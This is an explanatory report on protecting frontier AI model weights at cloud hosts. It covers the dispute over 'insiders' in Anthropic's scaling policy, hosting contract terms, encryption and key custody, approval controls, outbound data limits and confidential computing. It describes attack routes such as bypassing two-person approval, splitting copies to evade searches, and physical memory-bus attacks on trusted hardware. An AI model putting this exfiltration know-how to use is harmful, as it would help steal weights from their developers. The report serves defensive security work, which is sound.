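A public dispute over Anthropic's framework shows how much can depend on one undefined word. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security promise because of the cloud providers it used.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" under its ASL-3 Security Standard, which applies to its more dangerous models. The attackers it covered included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. It excluded both states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with the resources of a state. A footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning any insider with standing access to "systems that process model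 weights" or the ability to request such access for a limited period, but it didn't define "insider".

Habryka concluded that Anthropic couldn't be keeping its promise to withstand corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google served Claude from many ordinary data centers, and Microsoft had just announced that it would do the same. He reasoned that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered the theft of the weights, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines holding them and could alter the visitor logs. Few machines withstand skilled people with that access. Habryka also cited Anthropic's own paper on what secure hosting would require, most of which was not yet standard practice in data centers.

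He didn't think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year, and said that Anthropic's choice of hosts wasn't especially reckless. He complained that Anthropic had made a specific promise and seemed not to be held to it.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, said the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. His answer at least means that Anthropic can't treat security in a partner's facilities as solely the partner's responsibility. Anthropic's policy also rules this out, since it requires the company to document how models meet the standard in a third party's environment.

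Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, gave a different defense. He said the footnote about sophisticated insiders put the threat out of scope. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies, citing the definition of insider threats used by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their own partners.

Habryka objected that this reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when he and the people he had asked expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights, and that he wasn't sure why the footnote referred to access to "systems". By the end of the exchange, he held that Anthropic should withstand attacks from partner employees who could physically reach the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights. His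 impression was that it did, though he said he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

The developer promises to stop everyone except insiders with access, so the scope of the promise depends on who counts as an insider. Suppose that, at the hypothetical companies, 60 of the developer's engineers, 300 of the provider's staff and 40 of the landlord's staff can reach the servers. All 60 engineers and five of the provider's staff are authorized to handle the weights. If "insider" means the developer's own employees, the promise leaves out 60 people. If it means anyone authorized to handle the weights, the promise leaves out 65. If it means anyone who can reach the servers, the promise leaves out all 400, including the provider's and landlord's staff.

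Habryka had the stronger argument about the text. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and in its stated reason for the exclusion, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic also refers to the small number of "employees" who might be capable of stealing a model. But that doesn't establish that Anthropic broke its promise. Once Karnofsky accepted that unauthorized partner staff were in scope, nobody in the discussion could show whether the protections would stop them. One participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can log in and read a customer's data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to the hardware have other methods.

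Under the policy, Anthropic would resolve unintentional ambiguities in the text by following the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, and would aim to clarify them in the next update. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy without supplying one. The February 2026 risk report kept corporate espionage in scope but excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it again defined by their access to "systems". Version 3.4 of the policy, effective in July 2026, no longer fixes a list of controls for each future tier. One of its recommendations for the industry mentions "malicious employees and other insiders", which suggests that some insiders are not employees, but it doesn't identify them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic kept the same exclusions in August and warned that its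 exposure grows as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security maturity. The company also redacted its caveats on six of ten listed controls.

The ambiguity could now have legal consequences, since California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework. However, Anthropic states that it handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents, so anyone checking the company's legal duties has to read those as well as the policy.

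### Contract terms that settle the question

A hosting contract can easily remove this kind of doubt by defining people according to what they can do. The example developer might write that "privileged person" means anyone, whoever employs them, who can log in to, open, move or reconfigure a machine that holds the weights. If the contract adds people who can direct or approve such access, the definition also covers provider executives who can order it.

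The contract should then limit what privileged persons may do. At Frankfurt, for example, a provider employee could open a server holding weights only with a repair ticket, a second person present and prior notice to the developer. Emergencies need a separate rule, because staff could otherwise call any repair an emergency. In a fire or a dangerous electrical fault, the provider could act at once but would have to report who entered and what they touched. Many large cloud companies also build competing models, so the contract should bar the provider from inspecting or using the weights for its own research and keep its model developers off the list of privileged persons.

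The developer needs audit rights to check any of this. A large provider will probably refuse to let every customer inspect its buildings, and will offer its existing reports instead. The developer could accept those reports for ordinary controls and insist on its own tests for the few that matter most, such as access to the management plane. An independent assessor acceptable to both companies could do the testing, perhaps for several customers at once. The audit clause has to name both sites and include the landlord's area, since a right to audit "the provider's facilities" may not cover space the provider doesn't own. It should also set deadlines for repairs, because the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to assess how quickly providers fix vulnerabilities but gives no number of days.

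The contract should require the provider to notify the developer of any suspected access to a machine holding the weights, any missing drive and any unexplained gap in the logs. If the provider has to report only a "confirmed theft of customer data", it can investigate for months while a thief runs the model. Copying a legal definition of an incident would also be a mistake. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and a rival could copy the weights without injuring anyone. The notice must arrive early enough for the developer to meet its own reporting deadlines, and the contract should also require the provider to preserve logs and suspect hardware.

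The contract needs a separate term on subcontractors, because the provider can hand work to companies the developer has never heard of. The provider should give the developer a list of subcontractors that can reach the machines or the management plane, advance notice of additions, and a right to object before a new one gets access. The provider must also hold these subcontractors to the same duties it has. A right to object gives the developer little protection if the only remedy is to leave, since moving a model to another cloud could take months. A better remedy is for the provider to keep the new subcontractor away from the servers that hold the weights until it and the developer agree.

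The last term covers the end of the contract, when the developer will want proof that the provider has deleted every copy. The EU's Code requires signatories to protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, so the duty continues after the hosting contract ends if a forgotten backup still exists. A letter stating that the provider has deleted "all customer data" is very little proof. The developer should ask for a list of every drive that held the weights, including failed drives removed during the contract, with the serial number, erasure method and date for each. It can compare that list with its own register of locations. If the developer held the only encryption keys, destroying them makes the encrypted copies unreadable, but an unencrypted crash file on a technician's disk would still be readable.

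Financial compensation is the weak point in all of these terms. Cloud contracts usually cap the provider's liability, often at an amount tied to the fees paid, which may be far below the cost of training the model. Even uncapped damages wouldn't undo a theft of the weights. The developer should therefore require the provider to deliver the most important evidence, including the results of the Frankfurt tests, before the weights are sent, while the developer can still withhold them.

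## Protecting stored weights

Once the hosting contract assigns each duty, the two companies can start building the controls on stored weights. The first step is to find every copy, because they can't encrypt, monitor or delete a copy they don't know exists.

### Finding every copy

Suppose the developer in the example lists one master copy, 30 checkpoints from training, two backups and 20 serving copies (12 in Virginia and eight in Frankfurt). That makes 53 copies, and customers use only the 20 serving copies.

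The list is probably still incomplete. Storage systems take automatic snapshots, engineers make compressed versions for testing, and a version fine-tuned for the bank contains nearly everything in the original. RAND's 2024 study warns that a model can perform well with only four bits per weight. In the example, a four-bit version is 500 GB, half the size of the original, and would still be worth stealing. One of RAND's published controls calls for a central inventory of production models, which, read literally, excludes the 30 checkpoints.

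At SL2, RAND lets a developer either block unapproved copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, the weights may be stored in only a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each new full copy.

Copies of model weights are hard to find. Comparing digital fingerprints finds only exact duplicates, so it misses a 4-bit version of the same model. Searching for all files above a certain size, such as 50 GB, works better, but an insider can split a copy into smaller pieces. A developer that can prevent copying should therefore not rely on searches.

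### Encryption and keys

RAND calls for 128-bit encryption at SL1 and 256-bit at SL2. In practice, the weak point is more often where the weights are decrypted than the length of the key.

Many storage services encrypt a whole drive and unlock it when the server starts. Anyone logged in to the server can then read the files. If the developer encrypts the weight file itself, a storage administrator sees only encrypted data, and the file stays encrypted in backups and snapshots. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* also recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights.

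Usually a data key encrypts the weights file, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key never leaves the key management system. A server that needs the model sends the encrypted data key to this system, which checks the request and returns the decrypted data key. If somebody has copied the decrypted data key, replacing the master key doesn't help. The developer has to encrypt the file again with a new data key, and the thief can still read any old copy they took.

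Serving software sometimes keeps a decrypted copy of the weights on a local disk to restart quickly. The provider could then truthfully report that it encrypts its storage service even though the serving machines hold 20 readable copies.

Whoever controls the key system decides who can read the file, and there are three common arrangements.

| Who controls the keys | Whom this stops | Who can still get the weights |
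|---|---|---|
| The provider | Thieves who take a drive, and the landlord's technicians | The provider's administrators, and anybody who breaks into its key system |
| The developer, through the provider's key system | Also provider staff who can reach the storage but not the keys | Provider staff who run the key system |
| The developer, through a key system outside the provider's cloud | Also provider staff who run the provider's key system | Anybody who controls a server while it holds decrypted weights, and the developer's own key administrators |

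An outside key system suits the example best, because the developer is targeting SL4 and doesn't want to depend on the provider's staff. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, for example, announced in October 2026 that customers could protect stored data with keys from their own software, their own hardware device or another cloud. This is the vendor's own claim, so a developer should test the system before sending any weights.

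The drawback of an outside key system is that servers depend on the connection to it. If that connection fails, running servers can continue, but none can restart, and the bank may lose its service. A second key system reduces that risk but gives attackers another target. An outside system also does not protect weights that a server has already decrypted, although it can withhold a key until the server proves which software it is running.

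### Access and approval

RAND's SL3 list would allow up to 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work directly with them on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code with a limit on output. At least 45 of the 65 people authorized to handle the weights in the example must therefore lose the ability to copy them. RAND also bars third-party services from accessing the weights, so the five people who work for the provider should be able to repair the machines but not decrypt anything.

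Access by programs needs the same scrutiny as access by people. The serving program must read one version of the weights, but it does not need to open old checkpoints or write copies elsewhere. Permissions should also expire, since people change jobs and rarely ask to have their old access removed.

An interface can leak all of a model's weights even if it has no download option. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight, which an engineer could call repeatedly to copy every weight. Popular tools for debugging and for studying a model's internals give full access to the weights, so researchers who need these tools should work on an isolated network or under an output limit.

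Small individual quotas can together exceed the overall limit on how much of the weights may be let out. In its example, RAND suggests letting out less than 1 percent of the weights (10 GB) a year. It also suggests that each researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, they could take out 600 GB in a year, more than a complete 4-bit copy. The developer should set the total first and divide it among the researchers.

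The developer has to list the commands that require two-person approval, because NIST's catalog does not specify them. The list should include copying a full set of weights, exporting a key, changing permissions, raising a limit on outgoing traffic and deleting logs. It should also include appointing an approver, because otherwise one administrator can create a second account, make it an approver and use it to approve their own request.

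Approval software requires a second person to agree, but whoever administers the software may be able to skip that step. Thiergart and colleagues also allow split knowledge, in which two people hold different parts of a key and neither part works alone. This is harder to bypass but slower in an emergency, and losing one part can lock everybody out unless there are backup holders. Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST's suggestion to rotate the pairs of people, which makes collusion harder.

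At SL4, RAND adds a delay, for example 24 hours, before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. An attacker with two stolen laptops then can't propose a change, approve it and have it take effect overnight.

### The management plane

Nearly every data center server contains a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, which works even when the main machine is off. An administrator can use it to restart the server, replace its firmware or start it from a different disk. The developer's permissions don't prevent this, because only the operating system enforces them, and the administrator has bypassed it.

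The provider should therefore put these controllers on a separate network that neither the internet nor the serving machines can reach. Administrators should connect through one monitored gateway, using a hardware login device. The usual mistake is to run one management network for the whole data center. A password stolen from a technician who maintains another customer's machines then also gives access to the machines that hold the weights.

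CoreWeave says its staff get access only when a customer authorizes a specific task, and lose it when the task ends. A developer who is offered such a feature should check that it covers management controllers as well as ordinary logins.

RAND's SL3 also requires that machines storing weights not be shared with other organizations, and at SL4 the developer's hardware needs at least its own room. RAND suspected in 2024 that cloud providers' standard services couldn't meet the SL4 isolation requirements, though a more specialized service might. The example developer should get a price for such a service before committing to SL4.

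### Logs and deletion

A log is most useful when someone can predict what it should contain. Each of Frankfurt's eight servers reads the whole 1 TB file every time it starts. If all eight restarted three times last month, the storage log should show 24 full reads, and any additional full read needs an explanation.

From SL2 upwards, RAND requires logs that nobody can edit. At SL4, it requires hardware to enforce this, for example a one-way link that lets records enter the log store but lets no command reach it. A cheaper first step is for each company to send its logs to the other as they are written, since one dishonest administrator is unlikely to control both copies.

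The developer can also leave a fake copy of the weights where no employee has reason to look, and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens it. RAND includes this measure at SL3 but notes that many experts think it is ineffective.

After an engineer deletes a checkpoint, the storage service may keep an earlier version, a snapshot and a copy in another building, sometimes for weeks. Destroying the encryption key makes all of these unreadable at once, but if 30 checkpoints share one key, the developer can't destroy it without losing the checkpoints it wants to keep. The developer should therefore give each checkpoint a separate data key and an expiry date when the training software first saves it.

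An assessor can test the storage controls with fairly simple experiments, using dummy files wherever possible.

| Control | Evidence to ask for | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Copy inventory | A fresh search of all storage, compared with the list | The search finds an unlisted copy, or the list never gets shorter |
| Encryption at rest | A sample read directly from a serving machine's disk | Readable weights in a temporary folder |
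| Key custody | A trial in which the developer withdraws a key and restarts a server | The server loads the model anyway |
| Least privilege | Every person and program able to read a full copy, with the date of last use | Accounts that have not used their access for months |
| Two-person approval | An attempt by one administrator to export a dummy file | Approvals that arrive within seconds, or frequent emergency overrides |
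| Management plane | An attempt to reach a remote console from a serving machine | The console answers, or administrators share a login |
| Logs | Full reads of the weights matched against server restarts | Unexplained reads, or gaps that coincide with maintenance |
| Deletion | An attempt to restore a deleted checkpoint | The restored file opens |

### Moving weights between sites

The developer has to send the file to Frankfurt at least once, and again for every new version. Encrypting the network link is useful but not enough. CoreWeave, for instance, encrypts traffic on its backbone with MACsec, a standard that normally protects one stretch of cable at a time. The equipment at the end of each stretch decrypts the traffic before passing it on. The developer should encrypt the file before it leaves Virginia, and let the Frankfurt servers open it only with a key from the developer's own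 key system.

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series on every link between sites, made by different suppliers. If one maker's firmware has a flaw, the other device still protects the traffic. Both must pass at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption modules. They have not yet settled how to provide spares for devices that cut the link when they fail.

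Someone who records the transfer today may be able to read it years later if the two sites' method of agreeing on a key turns out to be weak. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM, the American standard for quantum-resistant key agreement, but MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers found it far short of breaking the standard. On December 3, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the new standards and promised to retire older ones faster, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. The developer should therefore use ML-KEM at the highest strength its equipment supports. It should also combine ML-KEM with a method based on different mathematics, as the panel advises in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic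 Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, and make sure it can replace either one quickly.

An assessor should record a test transfer and check which method the two sites used. The control fails if one site accepts an older method whenever the other requests it, or if the link keeps carrying traffic with an encryption device switched off.

### Weight Enclaves and the limit on outgoing data

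All the controls described so far can fail, so Thiergart and colleagues add one that should still work if an attacker gets past the rest. They keep the weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network that contains only the systems that must use the weights directly, such as those that train and run the model. Staff test and sign every program before it runs there, and nobody can write code interactively inside. Each enclave stays within one building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

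A limit on outbound bandwidth works because a model's answers are usually tiny compared with its weights, so a connection can be fast enough to deliver the answers but too slow to copy the weights quickly. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer takes about 93 days, which gives the security team time to detect it.

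A thief may not need to copy the full terabyte. RAND advises developers to assume the stolen copy would be compressed to 4 bits per weight, and to allow for the possibility that part of a model is useful on its own. It recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1 TB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | RAND's cautious size (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
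| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

The last row corresponds to RAND's suggestion for SL4 that all connections combined should carry no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a limit, which they say should depend on the size of the model and the attackers it faces.

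The limit on outbound data has to cover every network path. If the backup network moves 1 TB each night at full speed, slowing the customer connection does not protect the weights. The limit must also apply to all sites combined, because a thief could halve the time by taking half the file from Virginia and half from Frankfurt. When the developer needs to move a full copy, Thiergart and colleagues recommend sending an encrypted drive.

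NIST's control on preventing exfiltration, which the draft adapts, already requires tests. The assessor should ask for a test in which staff try to send a large dummy file by every route at once, including the backup and management networks. A common sign of failure is a limit that somebody raised for an urgent transfer and never lowered.

Limits on outbound data break down when a model serves the public at large scale. A service that sends one million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, emits 4 megabytes a second, or 1 TB in about 2.9 days. Any limit that allows this traffic would also allow a thief to extract 1 TB of weights in less than three days. The thief would have to displace or disguise real answers, which monitoring might catch, but using only 5 percent of the traffic would still yield the full file in about 58 days.

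RAND's SL4 figure, by contrast, allows about 400 tokens a second, which ten users receiving 40 tokens a second each would use up. An operator can save some capacity by removing a model's reasoning text before an answer leaves the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest, but not nearly enough for mass serving. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts, some of whom thought output limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. On these numbers, output limits are practical for internal research but not for mass serving.

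The example developer can use both approaches. It should put the master copy, the checkpoints and the backups behind a very low output limit, since no customer needs them. For the 20 serving copies, it can use another of RAND's SL4 measures, which is simple hardware at the boundary that can't run arbitrary code and passes only requests and answers. It should also record that these copies don't meet RAND's suggested output limit, so that nobody describes the service as fully SL4.

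### What the European specification requires

ETSI, a European standards organization, published a more modest set of requirements in May 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033) is meant for designers of the platforms that train and run models. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference is important for weights.

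A conforming platform must keep stored models confidential and prevent one customer from reaching another's content. It must check the identity and permissions of every person and system before granting access, and it must prohibit remote access with root privileges (full control of a machine). Its debugging ports must be disabled after manufacture. It must also log events involving models and protect the logs from unauthorized access.

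ETSI's specification recommends, but does not require, that customers manage their own keys, so a provider could conform while holding every customer's keys itself. It also only recommends tying decryption to particular AI chips, checking that a model is unaltered before use and making log entries impossible to change. It doesn't require an inventory of copies or two-person approval, and it sets no minimum key length for stored models.

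The platform must be able to resume interrupted training from the point where it failed, which in practice means keeping recent checkpoints. The developer needs to list these extra copies of the weights in its inventory, with expiry dates.

An annex also recommends using the baseboard management controller to recover a damaged platform, and connecting the controller to the portal staff use to manage devices. A provider that connects them must isolate the portal as strictly as the controllers, or an attacker with one stolen portal login could reach every server.

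If a provider offers conformity with TS 104 033 as evidence, the developer should find out which recommendations the provider has adopted and make them requirements in the hosting contract.

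## Protecting weights while the model is running

Weights can be encrypted in storage, but the model can't answer questions until they are decrypted, because the processor has to combine the customer's text with the actual numbers. Every server that runs the model therefore holds a readable copy for as long as the service is on. In the running example, the provider owns all 20 of those servers.

The provider's administrators can reach the weights of a running model through the host operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several virtual machines. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also lists other customers and anyone with physical access as people who could reach them.

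### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing prevents the cloud provider's own software from reading the weights. The developer runs its serving program inside a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and host operating system never hold. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs, which do most of the computation when a model runs.

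Encryption alone would not be enough, because a dishonest administrator could start an unprotected machine and wait for the developer to send it the key. Remote attestation closes that gap. When one of the Frankfurt servers starts, the exchange should go roughly like this:

1. The CPU computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software it loads into the virtual machine. Any change to that software changes the measurement.
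2. The virtual machine requests the decryption key from the developer's key service. The service replies with a random number that it uses only once, so nobody can replay yesterday's evidence.
3. The CPU signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a temporary public key. The GPU signs a report on its own state. Both signatures trace back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The key service checks the signatures, looks for revoked certificates and compares the measurements with the versions that the developer has approved.
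5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only that virtual machine can open it. The machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. If anything differs, the service sends no key.

The list of approved measurements is now as sensitive as the key. An engineer who can add an entry could approve a serving program that copies the weights out, and the hardware would correctly attest that the approved program was running. Adding an entry should therefore be one of the commands that need two people's approval.

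An assessor can test the exchange without real weights. The developer encrypts a dummy file and runs three separate trials, one with a changed line in the serving program, one with the GPU's protection turned off, and one on a server with outdated firmware. The key service should refuse to release the key in all three. A likely failure is that the service records the mismatch but sends the key anyway, because somebody switched off enforcement during an outage and forgot to turn it back on.

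### What the hardware protects, and from whom

| Part of the server | Protection | Who loses access to the weights | Who may still reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU and its memory | The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory | The provider's remote administrators, and other customers | Anybody who can tamper with the hardware, or who exploits a flaw in the serving program |
| GPU and its memory | Hardware firewalls close off a protected region | The same people, even if they control the host operating system | Anybody who can defeat the GPU's firmware or attack the chip |
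| Links between the chips | The chips encrypt what they send | Anybody who taps the connection | Anybody who controls the chip at either end |

Descriptions differ on whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the GPU decrypts them as it loads them into the protected region. Thiergart and colleagues also treat data in the memory of accelerators (chips specialized for AI, including GPUs) as unencrypted during computation. In either case, an administrator can't read the weights with ordinary software, but the difference matters if somebody physically attacks the chip. The developer should find out which description fits the GPUs it is renting.

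NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that the company's design doesn't cover flaws in the application, network connections between applications, or storage outside the protected machine. A customer who exploits a flaw in the developer's serving program, for example, is already inside the protected machine. The design also doesn't prevent an operator from shutting the service down at any time.

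Confidential computing replaces much of the developer's trust in the provider with trust in the chip makers, whose work outsiders can check only in part. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that just one component of NVIDIA's system, a driver module, was open source. The researchers tested what they could, reported weaknesses to NVIDIA and had to make informed guesses about the rest.

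In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD's SEV-SNP that let a malicious cloud host read and alter protected memory and forge attestation reports without touching the hardware. They confirmed it on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD released firmware fixes for those processors and two older generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A fix helps only if the provider installs it, so the key service should refuse machines running firmware older than a set minimum version.

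### What it costs in speed

Confidential computing slows a well-configured model by only a few percent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a slowdown of 4 to 8 percent on NVIDIA's H100, which shrank as the GPU handled more requests together. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its additional layer of attestation software did not slow the model further on the newer H200.

Asad and Grunseid made the most detailed measurements on current hardware. They ran the same workloads on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, first with the protection on and then with it off.

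| Workload on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Serving on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving with unsuitable software or settings | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

Much of the variation comes from how the software sends work to the GPU. Each instruction passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step, the protection made a step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling all the instructions into one package reduced the slowdown to 4 percent. Traffic between GPUs causes a separate slowdown that bundling doesn't remove, which accounts for the slower training.

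Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting low figures. Their paired comparisons are still good evidence, and they also report unfavorable results. They didn't measure attestation, the time a protected machine takes to start, or traffic between separate machines, so a model spread over several servers could lose more performance.

In the example, each server could hold the 1 TB model on eight B200s. A 3 percent loss across 20 servers is less than one server's capacity. A 35 percent loss would require 11 more servers, each with another full copy of the weights to protect. If the provider quotes a loss that high, the developer should suspect the software settings before giving up on confidential computing. The developer's engineers will also lose some diagnostic tools, because NVIDIA disables detailed GPU tracing in confidential computing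 mode to prevent leaks of protected data.

### Physical attacks

Intel and AMD built their protections against hostile software. Their threat models, which list the attacks a product should withstand, exclude attacks that require physical access, so neither company promises to stop a cloud provider's technician who opens the server and tampers with the hardware.

In 2025, researchers published three working physical attacks. WireTap and Battering RAM captured protected data on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on servers with newer DDR5 memory and affects both TDX and SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek reported that it also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's protection.

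Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed another attack, DDRop, in September 2026. It requires control of the server's software, brief physical access and equipment costing less than $200. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines on Intel TDX and could forge attestation, but that the effect on AMD was more limited. A simple software patch can't fix the problem, and both companies again placed the attack outside their threat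 models.

These results undermine one score in RAND's 2024 table, which gave a criminal syndicate at most a 20 percent chance of breaking the physical security of hardware. A syndicate that has recruited both a technician and an administrator at the provider could now work from a published design. It would still need to get into the room and avoid notice, so the attack remains much harder than using a stolen password.

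The vendors' position is defensible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that designers accepted weaker resistance to physical attack in return for very low overhead, and concludes that customers must still trust the cloud provider to secure the hardware. NVIDIA, by contrast, describes the cloud provider as untrusted in its design. This is accurate for the provider's software and remote administrators, but not for people who can open the machine. Habryka made the same objection in the dispute over who counts as an insider at Anthropic's hosts, and attacks published since 2025 support it.

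Confidential computing makes the rules about Frankfurt's server room more important for the example developer. The contract terms on who may open a server, and who must be present, address the physical attacks that Intel's and AMD's protections don't cover. If the landlord won't enforce those terms, the developer should not let its key service send keys to Frankfurt, even if the attestation reports look good.

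### Which machine is answering

An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge reports that pass every mathematical check. The attacker may not need one of the provider's machines, because a genuine server bought elsewhere also has a valid key from the same manufacturer. The developer's key service should therefore accept only chips listed in the provider's inventory for each room.

Attestation also shows which software is running but not where it is running. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a study of the protocol that combines attestation with ordinary encrypted connections. The study found that an attacker could divert a connection so that a client verifies a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways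 of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The affected systems include Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

A developer should ask the supplier of its key service for the results of tests against this attack. It can also match the keys it sends against server restarts, as it does with reads of the stored file, because a key sent without a matching restart could mean that another machine has the weights.

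### What accelerators still lack

RAND's list for SL4 includes confidential computing, but SL5 requires more than any current accelerator offers. Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator that protects the weights by itself, even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or attacks the chip. They identify three main gaps.

On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, memory isolation and code checking depend on the CPU's protection, so an attacker who defeats that protection can also undermine the GPU, as TEE.fail demonstrated. The draft would have the accelerator control its own memory and keep its keys in a store that the rest of the server can't reach.

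Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks. The draft calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted, and suggests that a chip could erase sensitive data when it detects an intrusion.

The last gap is that current accelerators cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this with firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order. Another proposal is to run only large, fixed blocks of code, each verified as a whole. Developers could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would make their software harder to write.

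New hardware features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chip makers while they are still planning their designs. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, and a tamper-proof module for storing and protecting weights eighth.

Some accelerators may not support confidential computing at all. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 reported that Google's TPUs did not yet support it, and that Anthropic ran models on TPUs, Amazon's chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. A developer that uses several kinds of chip should check each one, because a thief can target the least protected.

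### Three ways to host a running model

The developer could combine these pieces in at least three ways, which differ mainly in who operates the building.

| Design | What protects the weights | What the developer gives up | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cloud with attestation | Confidential computing and the developer's key service | Protection from people who can tamper with the hardware | In use, but only with some chips and providers |
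| Weight Custody Manifest | The same hardware, with release conditions that the developer signs | Control over the building, its staff and some of the logs | Preview for software developers |
| RAND's secure inference data center | A purpose-built facility with one-way links | Connectivity, frequent updates and easy repairs | Proposed design |

**Standard cloud with attestation** suits the 20 serving copies in the example, because customers can use the model in the normal way and the loss of speed is small. The developer has to check what the provider sells, because a service can offer attestation without protecting the weights in memory. CoreWeave, for example, announced in October 2026 that customers could verify its servers through attestation, but it was still planning its protection for data in use on NVIDIA's new Rubin GPUs, which would begin with selected bare-metal servers. A contract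 should therefore name both attestation and protection of the weights in memory.

**Weight Custody Manifest.** OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released this open standard in September 2026 for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. The Pentagon contractor in the example might be such a customer. The developer signs a set of conditions and delivers encrypted weights, and a key service releases the key only to a machine that meets the conditions. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains that the arrangement must also handle later software updates and expired authorizations. The developer can withdraw access but can't recall weights that somebody has already copied.

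OPAQUE published a suite of 91 tests with the standard. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains that the tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A perfect score therefore shows that the code follows its own rules, but not that any real server is secure. The public demonstration runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary process with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, but a developer would still need to repeat the test on the contractor's own machines.

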